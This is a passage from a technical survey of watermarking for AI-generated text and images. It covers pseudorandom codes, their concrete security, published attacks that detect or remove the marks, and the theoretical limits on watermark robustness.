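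| Dyseryn and colleagues | Substitutions up to just below 1/6 | Yes | Plausibly subexponential |

The error limit of 1/6 is a serious restriction for text. When a model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, Christ and Gunn's sampler gets 20 per cent of the codeword bits wrong, so a text made of such choices would exceed the limit before anyone edited it. The limit is also too low for Huang and colleagues' conversion, which needs a code that tolerates an error rate above 1/4.

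Chen, Mao and Yi (2026), in *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes*, replace parity checks with a different hidden structure, which the decoder finds by searching small windows of the codeword. Security relies on a new variant of LPN in which the public matrix is the product of a random dense matrix and one with a planted pattern. They suggest that the same template could yield codes based on learning with errors, a relative of LPN that cryptographers have studied intensively for encryption. They also construct a public-key code that stays secure when the adversary can query the decoder before receiving the string it has to classify. The security proof for this code does not treat a hash as a random function.

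## Tests of indistinguishability at practical sizes

A proof that an adversary's advantage is negligible gives no figures for the fixed size at which a provider runs the scheme. A concrete security claim for that size states how long an attack runs, how many marked outputs it needs and how large an advantage it achieves.

Christ and Gunn's security proof for pseudorandom codes is asymptotic, so it does not determine how many possible parity checks an attacker must search at a given codeword length. It requires t, the number of bits in each secret parity check, to grow in proportion to log n, where n is the codeword length, but it does not fix the constant. For n = 16,384, setting t to half of log₂ n gives 7-bit checks, of which there are about 2⁸⁶. Setting t to log₂ n gives 14-bit checks, of which there are about 2¹⁶⁰. The theorem covers both ways of scaling t, although the second gives an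 attacker about 2⁷⁴ times as many checks to search.

Cryptographers measure concrete security in bits. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ basic operations. They usually divide the running time by the chance of success, so an attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ operations and works once in 2²⁸ attempts also counts as 128 bits. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about ten trillion years for 2¹²⁸ operations and about one second for 2⁶⁰. An ordinary processor core that performs a billion per second needs about 20 hours for 2⁴⁶ and a few milliseconds for 2²².

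### Attacks on parity-check codes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, worked out such figures for Christ and Gunn's text watermark and for the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues. They assume that the attacker has the public encoding key, meaning the matrix G and the pad z, which the security proofs allow. They describe three attacks:

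- **Check recovery** detects the watermark by finding some of the secret parity checks. It needs the encoding key and a supply of marked outputs. Because it splits the search into two halves, its cost is close to the square root of the number of possible checks.
- **The weak-key attack** detects the watermark when two positions of the codeword always carry the same bit before the encoder adds noise. It needs the encoding key and marked outputs, and it works only on keys with this defect.
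- **Noise recovery** removes the watermark. From the encoding key and one marked output, the attacker works out which bits the encoder's noise flipped, and can then avoid flipping any of them back. If the encoder flips 20 per cent of the bits and a random editor flips another 20 per cent, some flips cancel and 32 per cent of the bits end up wrong. The attacker gets 40 per cent with the same number of changes.

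The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the work each attack requires. The second column is the logarithm of the number of possible checks, which Wang and colleagues treat as the claimed security level. The weak-key figures include the expected number of keys an attacker must examine before finding a weak one.

| Scheme and bits per check | Possible checks | Check recovery | Weak keys | Noise recovery |
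|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, n = 2¹⁷, t = 3 | 48 | 21 | 23 | 72 |
| Text, n = 2¹⁷, t = 7 | 107 | 52 | 43 | 74 |
| Text, n = 2¹⁷, t = 14 | 202 | 100 | 94 | 73 |
| Image, n = 2¹⁴, t = 3 | 39 | 22 | 23 | 57 |
| Image, n = 2¹⁴, t = 7 | 86 | 45 | 56 | 49 |

With three-bit checks, detection takes about 2²² operations. Even with the seven-bit checks that Gunn and colleagues recommend for cryptographic security, the image scheme provides less than 46 bits of security.

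Wang and colleagues also ran the two detection attacks on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 128 keys and 16 images per key. With three-bit checks, check recovery detected 93 per cent of marked images and the weak-key attack 96 per cent, both without false alarms. When the attacker inverted the images with networks from the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the rates fell to 61 per cent for check recovery and 95 per cent for the weak-key attack. Four-bit checks were harder to attack, with check recovery finding at least one check for 79 per cent of the keys and only 2.3 per cent of the keys being weak.

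The text experiments are weaker evidence about real use. At sampling temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the watermark's own detector failed to find the watermark in the output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The attacks therefore used text generated at 1.8, which was nearly unreadable. (A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely.) Christ and Gunn's strict detection threshold is partly responsible for the failures. For the 18,432-bit codewords in this experiment, with three-bit checks, it tolerates about 22 per cent wrong bits. A threshold of five standard deviations would tolerate about 33 per cent, if the checks are treated as independent.

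None of these results contradicts a theorem. When t grows with log n, the computation needed to recover the checks grows faster than any polynomial, as the proof requires. The removal attack introduces non-random errors, which Christ and Gunn's robustness theorem does not cover.

### If the encoding key stays secret

A provider that both generates images and checks them for the watermark does not need to publish the encoding key, and Gunn and colleagues treat it as part of the secret key. An outsider must then guess parity checks and test them on marked images. Gunn and colleagues estimate that this search takes about nᵗ⁻¹ operations, counting each query to the model as one operation.

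With three-bit checks, secrecy makes little difference because an attacker can find a check by guessing. The key contains about 15,800 of the 2³⁹ possible checks, so roughly one guess in 46 million (2²⁵·⁵) is right. With seven-bit checks, the same calculation gives about 2⁷² guesses to find one, compared with 2⁴⁵ operations for an attacker who has the encoding key. Gunn and colleagues did not try to optimise the search, so a better method may need fewer.

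They had warned against using the scheme for steganography. Christ, Golowich and colleagues, a group that includes both inventors of pseudorandom codes, also wrote that a motivated attacker can often learn the detection key at practical sizes, and they responded by designing a code without short checks. Both papers predate the cryptanalysis, and neither discusses noise recovery.

### Which weaknesses a designer can repair

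Weak keys come from a shortcut in the software. The text scheme's key generator draws 1 per cent of the rows of G at random and makes each remaining row by adding t − 1 of those rows. For n = 2¹⁷ and t = 3, there are only about 860,000 possible sums for 130,000 rows, so many rows are identical. Each identical pair links two positions of the codeword. About 7 per cent of keys are weak at t = 5, and the chance of a weak key is 2⁻⁶⁹ at t = 14.

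Wang and colleagues propose drawing the secret checks first and computing G from them, which makes weak keys very rare. Generating a key then takes on the order of n³ steps instead of n².

The image scheme has a separate problem with noise. Gunn and colleagues set the noise rate for three-bit checks at 1.8 per cent, so that any 39 given positions are all free of noise half the time. This low rate makes the noise easy to recover. Longer checks worsen the problem, because at seven bits the rate falls to 0.8 per cent and the work required for removal drops from 2⁵⁷ to 2⁴⁹.

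The proposed remedies are to add more noise and use longer checks, both of which reduce the scheme's tolerance for blurring and compression. Using longer checks also means giving up the decoder that reads messages from the image, since it works only with short ones.

Wang and colleagues tested watermark removal on 100 images with three-bit checks. The mark disappeared from 67 per cent of them when each colour value could change by at most 8 of its 255 levels, from 89 per cent with a limit of 12 and from 96 per cent with a limit of 16. Cryptanalysis probably contributed little to these rates. The published code appears to take the noise from the image generator instead of recovering it. The noise also affects only 1.8 per cent of the signs, so an attacker who can invert the image already sees almost the same pattern without any key. The paper does not compare the attack with one that skips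 noise recovery.

### The limit from output length

For text, Wang and colleagues find that the complexity of the removal attack depends on the length of the output. For n = 2¹⁷, it stays near 2⁷³ whatever the length of the checks. Longer checks allow G to have more columns, which makes the noise harder to recover, but they also require the encoder to add less noise. These effects nearly cancel, so only a longer codeword raises the complexity much. At n = 2²⁴ the complexity is still at most 2¹²², so they conclude that 128-bit security needs codewords longer than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) bits.

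They compare this with a model that writes at most 4,096 tokens, and later with one that writes 32,768. At a generous 32 bits per token, these limits give 2¹⁷ and 2²⁰ bits. Current models handle much longer texts. According to a price listing in overfeed.news' *OpenAI and Anthropic issue joint statement on cryptography weaknesses* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol Pro has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens. An answer must fit in this window along with its prompt, and the output limit may be lower still. At 17 bits per token, the figure for GPT-4's vocabulary, a full window holds 17.9 million bits, slightly more than the required length.

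The claim that 2²⁴ bits is far beyond any model's limit may therefore be out of date, but this helps a provider very little. An answer of 1,000 tokens has only 17,000 bits, about a thousandth of the requirement, even if the model could have written more. For images, the model fixes the size of the latent, and the largest that Wang and colleagues consider has 2¹⁶ coordinates.

The figure of 2²⁴ also depends partly on Christ and Gunn's strict threshold, which limits how much noise the encoder can add. With a threshold of six standard deviations, the same formula gives 128 bits of security at about n = 2²¹, or 123,000 tokens, which is an eighth of the original requirement but still the length of a novel.

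The other choice is the number of columns in G. Christ and Gunn did not specify a constant, so Wang and colleagues took the formula from the image scheme, and they list the best value as an open question. More columns would make the noise harder to recover, but the proof would then have to rely on the planted XOR assumption.

The proposed repairs also conflict with each other. At n = 2²⁴, the new key generator's n³ steps amount to 2⁷² operations, about as many as the removal attack takes at n = 2¹⁷. A provider would need a faster way to compute G.

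### Testing a text model without the key

An attacker who can only choose prompts and read replies, without seeing the model's probabilities or any part of the key, can still test for a watermark. In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) designed such tests for three families of text watermarks and tried them on seven open models, with and without watermarks.

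The first test looks for watermarks that favour certain tokens based on the few tokens before them. The tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a short list, and varies both the start of the sentence and the last few tokens before the choice. A model without a watermark may prefer one word, but that preference should not depend strongly and consistently on those last tokens. The test detected nearly all watermarks of this kind.

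The test also works on SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark. SynthID-Text uses a different sampling method, but its choices under a fixed key also depend on recent tokens. On the open model Gemma-7B, the median p-value over 100 runs was 0.000.

The second test targets the distortion-free watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues. Its key is a fixed list of m random entries, and each response starts reading the list at a random point. One prompt can therefore have at most m different answers. After N requests, the expected number of different answers is

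m · (1 − (1 − 1/m)ᴺ).

Gloaguen and colleagues requested 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long. An ordinary model should give nearly 1,000 different ones. For a watermarked model, the formula predicts 251 different continuations with a list of 256 entries and 791 with a list of 2,048. They detected the watermark at the 5 per cent significance level in every run, for both list lengths and all seven models. If an unmarked model never repeats itself, a single repetition is enough to detect the watermark. With 2,048 entries, the first repetition comes after about 57 requests on average.

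Schemes in the third family keep a cache of past contexts to avoid such repetition. If a context returns, the sampler uses ordinary randomness. But a provider cannot keep the cache forever. The tester asks the model to choose between two fruits 75 times while the context is in the cache, and 75 times with the cache cleared before each request. The first set of answers follows the model's true probabilities, while the second reflects the choice that the key favours.

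For the strongest watermark in this family, the median p-value was below 10⁻¹⁷ on every model. The test was less reliable for DiPmark, a gentler scheme. On Llama 2 13B, the test detected the weaker of its two settings in only 56 per cent of runs.

Gloaguen and colleagues estimate that the three tests cost less than $3, $0.30 and $0.10 per run at OpenAI's GPT-4o prices. They also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro and found no evidence of a watermark. Those models are now several generations old, and the tests could have missed a watermark from another family.

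The successful tests do not contradict any theorem, because distortion-freeness covers only one response at a time. For the third family, any guarantee across responses holds only while the record exists.

A provider can hide the repetitions by adding ordinary randomness. When the sampler ignored the key for a random 5 per cent of tokens, the second test no longer detected the 2,048-entry list (p = 0.65), but it still detected the shorter one. Switching the watermark off for every second request did not hide the repetitions.

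The undetectable scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir resists all such tests if its PRF is secure, but Gloaguen and colleagues consider it not yet practical. They built a simpler variant of Aaronson's sampler that, like the undetectable scheme, waits for enough entropy before watermarking. This variant was harder to detect without the key, but its watermark was also weaker.

### Failed tests and conditional proofs

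A watermark can be detectable even if one method fails to detect it, so only a successful test is conclusive. For example, a neural network could not recognise the marked images of Gunn and colleagues, but the key in that experiment was almost certainly weak, because all 128 keys that Wang and colleagues generated for the same scheme with three-bit checks were weak.

A weak key links two signs of the latent. Inversion and the encoder's noise made 7.4 per cent of the signs wrong, so the two linked signs should keep their usual relation in about 86 per cent of marked images, compared with half of ordinary images. A few hundred images are enough to find such a pair among all 134 million pairs, even without the encoding key. The network was trained on 7,500 marked images but did not learn the pattern.

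A proof of undetectability covers every efficient test, including those that nobody has thought of. But each proof depends on an assumption, such as the security of ChaCha20 or the hardness of LPN. An unconditional proof would imply that one-way functions exist, and therefore that P ≠ NP.

The evidence for these assumptions varies. Cryptographers have studied LPN for decades, but Chen and colleagues introduced their variant only in June 2026. Newer assumptions sometimes fail. Planted XOR failed for the number of columns that Christ and Gunn first chose, and Christ, Golowich and colleagues report that an earlier conjecture related to theirs, about scrambled codewords with no added noise, proved false for Reed–Solomon codes. They state their own conjecture for a wide class of codes, partly to give cryptanalysts a broad target.

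If an assumption fails, the reduction remains a correct theorem but no longer protects the watermark. Cryptography in everyday use can also be affected by such failures. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. They name no algorithm and are withholding their methods, so the statement is not evidence for or against the security of ChaCha20, LPN or any watermark built on them.

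## Removal attacks: theorems and measurements

Changing a single word can remove an undetectable watermark. The first text scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir uses the opening of a response as its nonce, so if someone replaces one word there, the detector computes unrelated numbers and the text looks unmarked. Their second version can still detect the watermark if one of several nonces is intact and enough unedited text follows it. But each nonce must contain about 128 bits of entropy, and Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues estimate in *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) that language models typically produce on the order of one bit per word. At that rate, a nonce is about 128 words long, and if an editor changes one word in 20 at random, only about one nonce in 700 survives.

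The proof of undetectability still holds for both versions, because it compares the marked model with the original and does not involve the detector. It would hold even if a provider replaced the detector with a program that always returns "false".

### Why the reduction does not cover removal

The earlier proofs turn an attacker who recognises the watermark into an attacker on the cipher, but this does not work for an attacker who removes it. Suppose a program R removes the mark from any image. To test whether a string of bits came from the cipher or from coin tosses, one could build an image from the bits and let R edit it. R would make the same kind of edits in both cases, and only someone with the key could tell whether it had removed a mark, so R's success does not show whether the cipher is secure.

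A remover also does not need to distinguish watermarked images from unwatermarked ones, because someone who received an image from a provider already knows that it carries the watermark.

Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking*, measured how much this helps against image watermarks. Their baseline is white noise, which adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the latent. Noise s times as large as the latent changes a fraction arctan(s)/π of the signs, so changing 20 per cent of them requires s = 0.73.

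In Gaussian Shading and in the image watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song, a bit changes when its latent coordinate crosses zero, so anyone who inverts an image can estimate how close each bit is to changing. By flipping the signs of the coordinates nearest zero, an attacker can change 20 per cent of the signs with a perturbation only 0.13 times as large as the latent, and the result still looks Gaussian. Lee and colleagues report that in some settings their attack needs up to 15 times less distortion than white noise. It requires one marked image and a good inversion method, but no key or detector. The attack does not reduce whatever undetectability the two watermarks had.

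### Robustness when the attacker sees many outputs

A robustness theorem must specify which changes the mark survives and what the attacker knows when choosing them. Lin and colleagues define the permitted changes using a rule for when two strings count as close and a minimum length. Their detector must accept any text containing a passage of at least that length that is close to one the attacker received, whatever surrounds it.

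Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, observed that earlier guarantees covered only one response to one prompt. Real users ask several questions and choose each one based on the previous answers. Alrabiah and colleagues illustrate the difference with a contrived model that watermarks its answers unless the prompt itself contains the watermark. A user with a single query can't exploit this rule, so the model is as robust as before under the older definition. A user with two queries can include the first answer in the second prompt and get unmarked text without editing it.

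Adaptive robustness requires the mark to survive even if the attacker has seen many outputs for prompts of its choice. Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir has this property. This is consistent with the scheme's fragility, because the theorem guarantees detection only if a long enough block survives intact. According to Alrabiah and colleagues, this corresponds to an error rate on the order of 1/λ, or less than 1 per cent for λ = 128.

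Cohen and colleagues state such guarantees in terms of how many blocks of the original output the edited text must approximate. In their construction, one block is enough to detect a yes-or-no mark, while recovering an L-bit message takes on the order of L·λ blocks. To trace a text to at least one of c colluding users, the number of blocks must also grow slightly faster than c², so a group of users can weaken tracing by combining their outputs.

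### What ideal pseudorandom codes add

Alrabiah and colleagues proved adaptive robustness to a constant fraction of errors for a slightly modified version of Christ and Gunn's code. In their game, the attacker has the public encoding key and chooses both the message and the encoder's random bits. The attacker then flips up to a fraction δ of the codeword's bits and wins if the decoder fails. Every efficient attacker has a negligible chance of winning for any δ below 1/2 if the code only signals that a mark is present, and for any δ below 1/4 if it carries a one-bit message.

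Neither limit can be raised. An attacker who may change half of the bits can make the codeword completely random. When the codeword encodes a message, the attacker can take one codeword for 0 and another for 1, which differ in about half of their positions. Some string differs from each in only about a quarter of the positions, and the decoder can return at most one of the two messages from that string.

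The proof requires the parity checks to be secret. A few well-chosen errors could defeat the detector, but choosing them requires knowing the checks. The encoding key is compatible with a huge number of checks, and the attacker cannot tell which ones the detector uses. Alrabiah and colleagues show that whichever δn bits the attacker flips, a typical candidate check still holds about as often as it would after random errors at the same rate, so the attacker gains almost nothing by choosing the bits carefully.

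The argument does not depend on LPN being hard, so the code would stay robust in this sense even if someone broke LPN and made the watermark detectable. But it requires many candidate checks, and practical parameters may not provide them. With three-bit checks and 16,384-bit codewords, there are about 2³⁹ possible checks, and each column of the encoding matrix rules out half of those remaining. The image scheme of Gunn and colleagues has at least 39 columns, so at most about one candidate remains besides the roughly 15,800 checks that the detector uses. An attacker with that encoding key can therefore treat nearly every remaining candidate as a real check, which agrees with the cryptanalysis in the previous section.

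Alrabiah and colleagues also define security against an attacker who can query the decoder. They compare the real code with an ideal service that answers each encoding request with a fresh random string and keeps a list of these strings. When asked to decode a string, the service returns the corresponding message if the string is within distance δn of one on the list, and otherwise rejects. A code is ideal if no efficient attacker can distinguish the code from this service. The decoder's answers then reveal nothing that the attacker could not work out by measuring distances itself.

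A decoder can fail this test by tolerating too many errors. If it sometimes accepts strings beyond the limit, which ones it accepts may reveal something about the key. The construction therefore includes a random seed in each message and uses a PRF to compute the encoder's random bits from that seed. The decoder recovers the seed, rebuilds the exact codeword and measures its distance from the received string. It also checks an authentication tag, which stops the attacker from forging valid messages.

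The resulting ideal codes tolerate any error rate below 1/4, assuming LPN is hard even for subexponential-time attackers. When the encoding key is public, the construction tolerates an error rate of at most 1/32, and its proof treats a hash function as a random function. All these results cover only substitutions, not insertions or deletions.

### Games for removing an image watermark

Lee and Chang define removal using games similar to those for encryption. Their IND0 and IND1 games test whether an attacker can recognise a marked latent, and two other games test whether the attacker can remove the mark.

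| Game | What the attacker receives | What it must do | Example of a scheme that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One latent | Say whether it is marked | Gaussian Shading |
| IND1 | Many latents labelled as marked or unmarked, then a new one | Say whether the new one is marked | The watermark of Gunn and colleagues |
| REM1 | Many labelled latents, then a new marked one | Remove the mark within a distance budget | Boundary hiding |
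| REM2 | As in REM1, plus the detector's answers to a batch of queries | Remove the mark within a distance budget | Lee and Chang's scheme |

They compare the step from REM1 to REM2 with the step from IND-CPA to IND-CCA1. In the IND-CCA1 game, the adversary can also have ciphertexts decrypted, but only before it receives the one it must attack. Both steps give the attacker access to an algorithm that uses the secret key. The parallel is not exact, because an IND-CCA1 adversary can base each query on earlier answers, while a REM2 attacker must submit all its queries at once.

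The removal games define security relative to white noise. A scheme is c-secure if no efficient attacker with budget ε removes the mark noticeably more often than white noise with budget cε. This does not guarantee that the mark survives, because if white noise with budget cε usually removes it, the definition allows an attacker with budget ε to do so too.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed a defence called boundary hiding. The provider rotates every marked latent by the same secret matrix, and the detector undoes the rotation before reading the signs. A rotated Gaussian is still Gaussian, so the distribution of images does not change, but the attacker can no longer see which directions matter. If the watermark is pseudorandom and its detector accepts every point close to a codeword, an attacker without a detector can do no better than adding white noise with the same budget.

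An attacker who can query a detector can reconstruct the rotation. For the 16,384-dimensional latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1, Lee and Chang used 16,384² queries, or about 268 million. They scored how well each recovered direction matched a true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random guess scores about 0.008. The average score was between 0.87 and 0.99, depending on how many errors the detector tolerated. Once the rotation is reconstructed, the attacker can remove the mark from any number of images as easily as if the provider had never hidden the boundary.

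The experiment took 23 hours on five GPUs, or about 3,200 queries per second. Stable Diffusion takes 2.5 seconds to generate an image, so the experiment evidently queried the detector with latents directly. An attacker who had to generate an image for every query would need about 21 years of GPU time for the images alone.

### The October 2026 theorem

Lee and Chang's own scheme adds a second rotation that changes with every image. As in *Gaussian Shading++*, the first half of the latent carries a codeword encoding a random nonce, and the provider computes the signs of the second half from that nonce. The sampler rotates the second half by a matrix computed from the nonce, then rotates the whole latent by a long-term secret matrix. The detector undoes the long-term rotation, reads the nonce from the first half and uses it to check the second half.

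The detector accepts only if both halves are nearly intact, but it tolerates more errors in the first half. The proof requires the two tolerances to differ by more than √(ln d · ln ln d / d) for a d-dimensional latent, which is about 3.7 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 2.1. With this gap, noise that breaks the first half almost certainly breaks the second half too. The detector's outputs therefore depend almost entirely on the second half, whose rotation changes with each image, and they reveal almost nothing about the long-term rotation.

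Lee and Chang prove that the scheme is √2-secure in the REM2 game. They replace every pseudorandom component with a truly random one and show by a hybrid argument that efficient attackers cannot notice the difference. The factor √2 allows for an attacker who knows which directions belong to each half, but not how the scheme rotates them within that half. Such an attacker can put its whole budget into half of the dimensions, giving each of them as much noise as white noise with a budget √2 times larger would. An attacker who knew the two halves could reach this bound, so the factor is tight.

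In the earlier example, where removal requires 20 per cent of the signs to be wrong, white noise had to be 0.73 times as large as the latent. Under the theorem, an attacker that cannot see the boundary would need a change at least about 0.51 times as large as the latent, compared with 0.13 for one that can.

The tests on Stable Diffusion mostly agree with the theory:

- **Quality:** the FID was 63.80 for 10,000 marked images and 63.46 for unmarked ones, with standard deviations of about 0.3.
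- **Ordinary damage:** on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the detector found the mark in 93 of 100 images after JPEG compression at quality 50 and in 96 after fairly strong Gaussian noise. The larger model SDXL did slightly better, with 94 and 98.
- **Regeneration:** the mark survived when another diffusion model added noise to the image and then removed it, at all three strengths tested.
- **Reconstructing the rotation:** the attack that broke boundary hiding scored at most 0.01.
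- **Targeted removal:** the attack from 2025 removed the yes-or-no mark from 8 per cent of images at the largest budget, exactly as often as white noise. With a 512-bit message, it succeeded for 19 per cent and white noise for 17 per cent.

The last test is weak evidence. It used 100 images, so the difference between 17 and 19 per cent is two images. The largest budget was only 0.23 times the length of a typical latent, too little for either method to succeed often. The test also covered only an attack that the scheme was designed to stop, so the case for security against other attacks depends on the theorem.

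The theorem does not cover attackers who choose each query after seeing earlier answers. Lee and Chang expect that such an attacker could recover both rotations with a number of queries roughly proportional to d², and they leave a defence to future work. They argue that rate limits would slow this attacker more than one who spreads a prepared batch across many accounts.

The REM2 attacker must finish its queries before it receives the image from which it has to remove the watermark. The theorem therefore doesn't cover attackers who test edited copies of that image, which anyone with access to a public detector could do.

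### The coding limit

Some limits hold for every scheme, however clever its cryptography. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that no sound detector can reliably survive independent changes to more than a fraction

1 − 1/q

of the symbols, where q is the number of possible symbols. For bits, the limit is one half.

To prove this, suppose an attacker replaces every symbol with a uniformly random one. Each new symbol equals the old one with probability 1/q, so about a fraction 1 − 1/q of the symbols change. The result is a uniformly random string independent of the key. A detector robust to this many changes would have to accept the string, which contradicts the soundness requirement that it reject such strings.

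Allowing more false alarms hardly helps detection. If the detector accepts at most a fraction c of random strings, it also detects at most a fraction c of marks after this attack, which for c = ½ is no better than flipping a coin.

The limit is exact, since Francati and colleagues also give a simple code that works at every error rate below it. Christ and Gunn's code tolerates any constant error rate below one half, so it is optimal for independent bit errors. With the 100,277 tokens of GPT-4's vocabulary as symbols, the limit is 99.999 per cent, but no practical scheme comes near it because a typical token has far too little entropy to carry a symbol that large.

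Francati and colleagues then measured how often common edits change the signs in the image watermark of Gunn and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the longest message that 16,384 signs could still carry at each error rate with an ideal code. It uses the formula 1 − h(p) for the capacity per sign, where p is the error rate and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Gesny and Giboulot (2026) apply this formula, which assumes independent errors, to such watermarks in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*.

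| Edit | Wrong signs | Mark found | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 10% | Yes | 8,700 |
| Noise, blur or colour adjustment | At most 26% | Yes | At least 2,800 |
| JPEG at 15% quality | 32% | Yes | 1,600 |
| WebP at similar quality | 34% | Yes | 1,200 |
| Mild crop, rescaled to full size | 48% in one example | No | 18 |

Compression visibly damaged the images without removing the watermark. Cropping barely changed how the images looked, but the detector failed to find the watermark in any of more than 1,000 tests.

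Francati and colleagues present the crop as an indication that the theoretical limit matters in practice. They acknowledge that a crop is a structured change, unlike the independent errors in the theorem. This matters because the cropped image still contains most of the original pixels in slightly different places. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again also recalculates every pixel, but it made only about 12 per cent of the signs wrong. The crop therefore probably works by shifting the image relative to the grid on which the detector reads the signs. A detector that tried many alignments might recover the mark, but it would need more computation and have a higher risk of false alarms.

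Even without realignment, the example with 48 per cent wrong signs still matched the original codeword in about 316 more positions than expected by chance, a surplus of almost five standard deviations. A provider who had stored the codeword could have noticed this remaining trace of the watermark. The real detector relies on parity checks instead, and with three-bit checks the surplus would make less than one additional check pass out of 15,800.

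### Watermarks in the Sand

A watermark can resist every small change and still fail if the attacker is free to make large ones. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark weak if it resists a specified set of changes, and strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

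- **A quality oracle.** The attacker can judge how well any candidate answers the prompt.
- **A perturbation oracle.** The attacker can make random changes that preserve quality with at least some fixed probability. Repeated changes must also be able to lead from any good answer to any other, and after enough steps the current answer must reveal almost nothing about where the process began.

The attacker starts with the marked answer, makes random changes and keeps only those that don't lower its quality. After enough steps, the result is nearly independent of that answer and therefore of the key. Soundness then implies that the detector will almost certainly classify it as unmarked.

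The attacker has to try on the order of t/ε changes, where t is the number of steps needed for the result to become nearly independent of the starting point and ε is the probability that a change preserves quality. In the basic version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with probability about (1 − f)/2, where f is the false-alarm rate. The factor of one half comes from assuming good mixing only among answers of at least median quality. Under a broader assumption, the probability approaches 1 − f, the highest that any attack can reach.

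The theorem applies to every watermark, including ideal pseudorandom codes, and even to detectors that know the prompt. It doesn't contradict the robustness theorems, because the final answer may be very far from the original. For example, a student hiding the source of an essay can submit a different essay that would get the same grade, rather than a paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 200-token news texts from Llama 2 7B with three watermarks. One was the distortion-free scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, who had found that their detector could still recognise 35-token texts after random edits to 40–50 per cent of the tokens. The attack raised this watermark's average p-value from below 0.0002 to 0.31, so the detector could no longer distinguish the texts from unmarked ones. GPT-4 judged the edited texts only slightly worse, with an average score of −0.07 on a scale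 from −1 to 1. A much weaker model made the edits, and GPT-4 preferred the watermarked text to that model's own writing in all 40 comparisons.

### The replies

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions with newer models. The researchers first checked whether the process forgets its starting point. They took two answers to the same prompt, repeatedly changed one of them, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. The models they used could identify the origin in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 steps.

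They also question whether a path of good answers always exists. Turning one good story, like Star Wars, into another, like The Lord of the Rings, by small steps might require passing through incoherent mixtures of the two. An attacker who accepts only good intermediate versions could then get stuck.

The quality oracle was unreliable too. The best automatic judge scored 77 per cent against human judgements on F1, a measure that combines missed and wrongly reported cases. The attacks removed the watermark from 26 per cent of texts on average, and from only 10 per cent counting only those that human reviewers considered at least as good as the original.

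These averages make the watermarks look safer than they were, because they cover 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, including methods that almost never worked. An attacker would choose the most effective method. After human review, the best method succeeded for about 49 per cent of texts with one watermark, 23 per cent with the second and 18 per cent with the third. These estimates are rough because reviewers looked at no more than 20 texts per combination.

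The test of origins is also stricter than an attacker needs, because a story can lose its watermark and keep its plot. In the most successful combination, sentence-by-sentence rewriting removed the watermark from 75 per cent of texts before quality review, although the models could still identify where the rewritten texts came from. The experiment therefore shows that the rewriting did not meet the theorem's conditions within those numbers of steps, but that an attacker can remove a watermark without meeting them.

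Harel-Canada and colleagues note that better judges could make the attacks more effective. Their experiments used models such as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. All three watermarks they tested bias the model's word choices, so the results provide little evidence about distribution-preserving schemes.

Zhang and colleagues expected progress in AI to favour the attacker. They imagined a model that could follow very precise instructions, so that an attacker could add an arbitrary condition to the prompt that only one good answer satisfies. The sampler would then have no choice between outputs, and so no way to embed a watermark. They presented this as a thought experiment because the models of 2023 could not evaluate even simple hash functions.

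### Distance and real edits

The positive theorems are stated in terms of changed bits or distances in the latent, but people edit words and pixels. Applying a theorem to a real edit requires knowing how many bits the edit changes or how far it moves the latent, and no theorem provides this for a paraphrase, a crop or a regenerated image.

Inversion introduces some errors even when nobody has edited the image. Suppose an image code tolerates up to 25 per cent wrong signs, the limit for an ideal code with a message. If inversion already gets 10 per cent wrong, an attacker needs to add only 15 percentage points to reach that limit.

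Distance in the latent is also a poor measure of how much an edit harms an image. Lee and colleagues tried a variant of their attack that moved the latent less but did not keep it Gaussian, and the images became noticeably worse. A crop that people barely notice, however, changes almost half of the latent's signs. A theorem about small distances therefore covers some edits that noticeably degrade the image and excludes others that barely change it.

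Lee and Chang treat inversion errors as random noise independent of the secret rotations. This assumption is reasonable for accidental errors, but an attacker may design an edit to cause errors in the inversion network's output. Lee and Chang exclude such attacks from their model and assess them by experiment.

Gesny and Giboulot try to analyze the watermark separately from the network. They first measure how much noise an edit adds to the latent, then calculate how many bits a given watermark loses at that noise level. The calculation is exact if the noise is white and Gaussian, and they report that this assumption is a good approximation for ordinary processing such as compression. The first step still requires a new measurement for every model, inversion method and type of edit. They consider robustness to geometric changes such as cropping an open problem, because the latent depends on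 the size of the image.

Errors in text are hard to count because a paraphrase inserts, deletes and reorders words as well as replacing them. A paraphrase can change most of the words on a page without changing the meaning, which is far outside the guarantees of even codes designed for insertions and deletions.

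## Reusing nonces and keys, within one provider and across several

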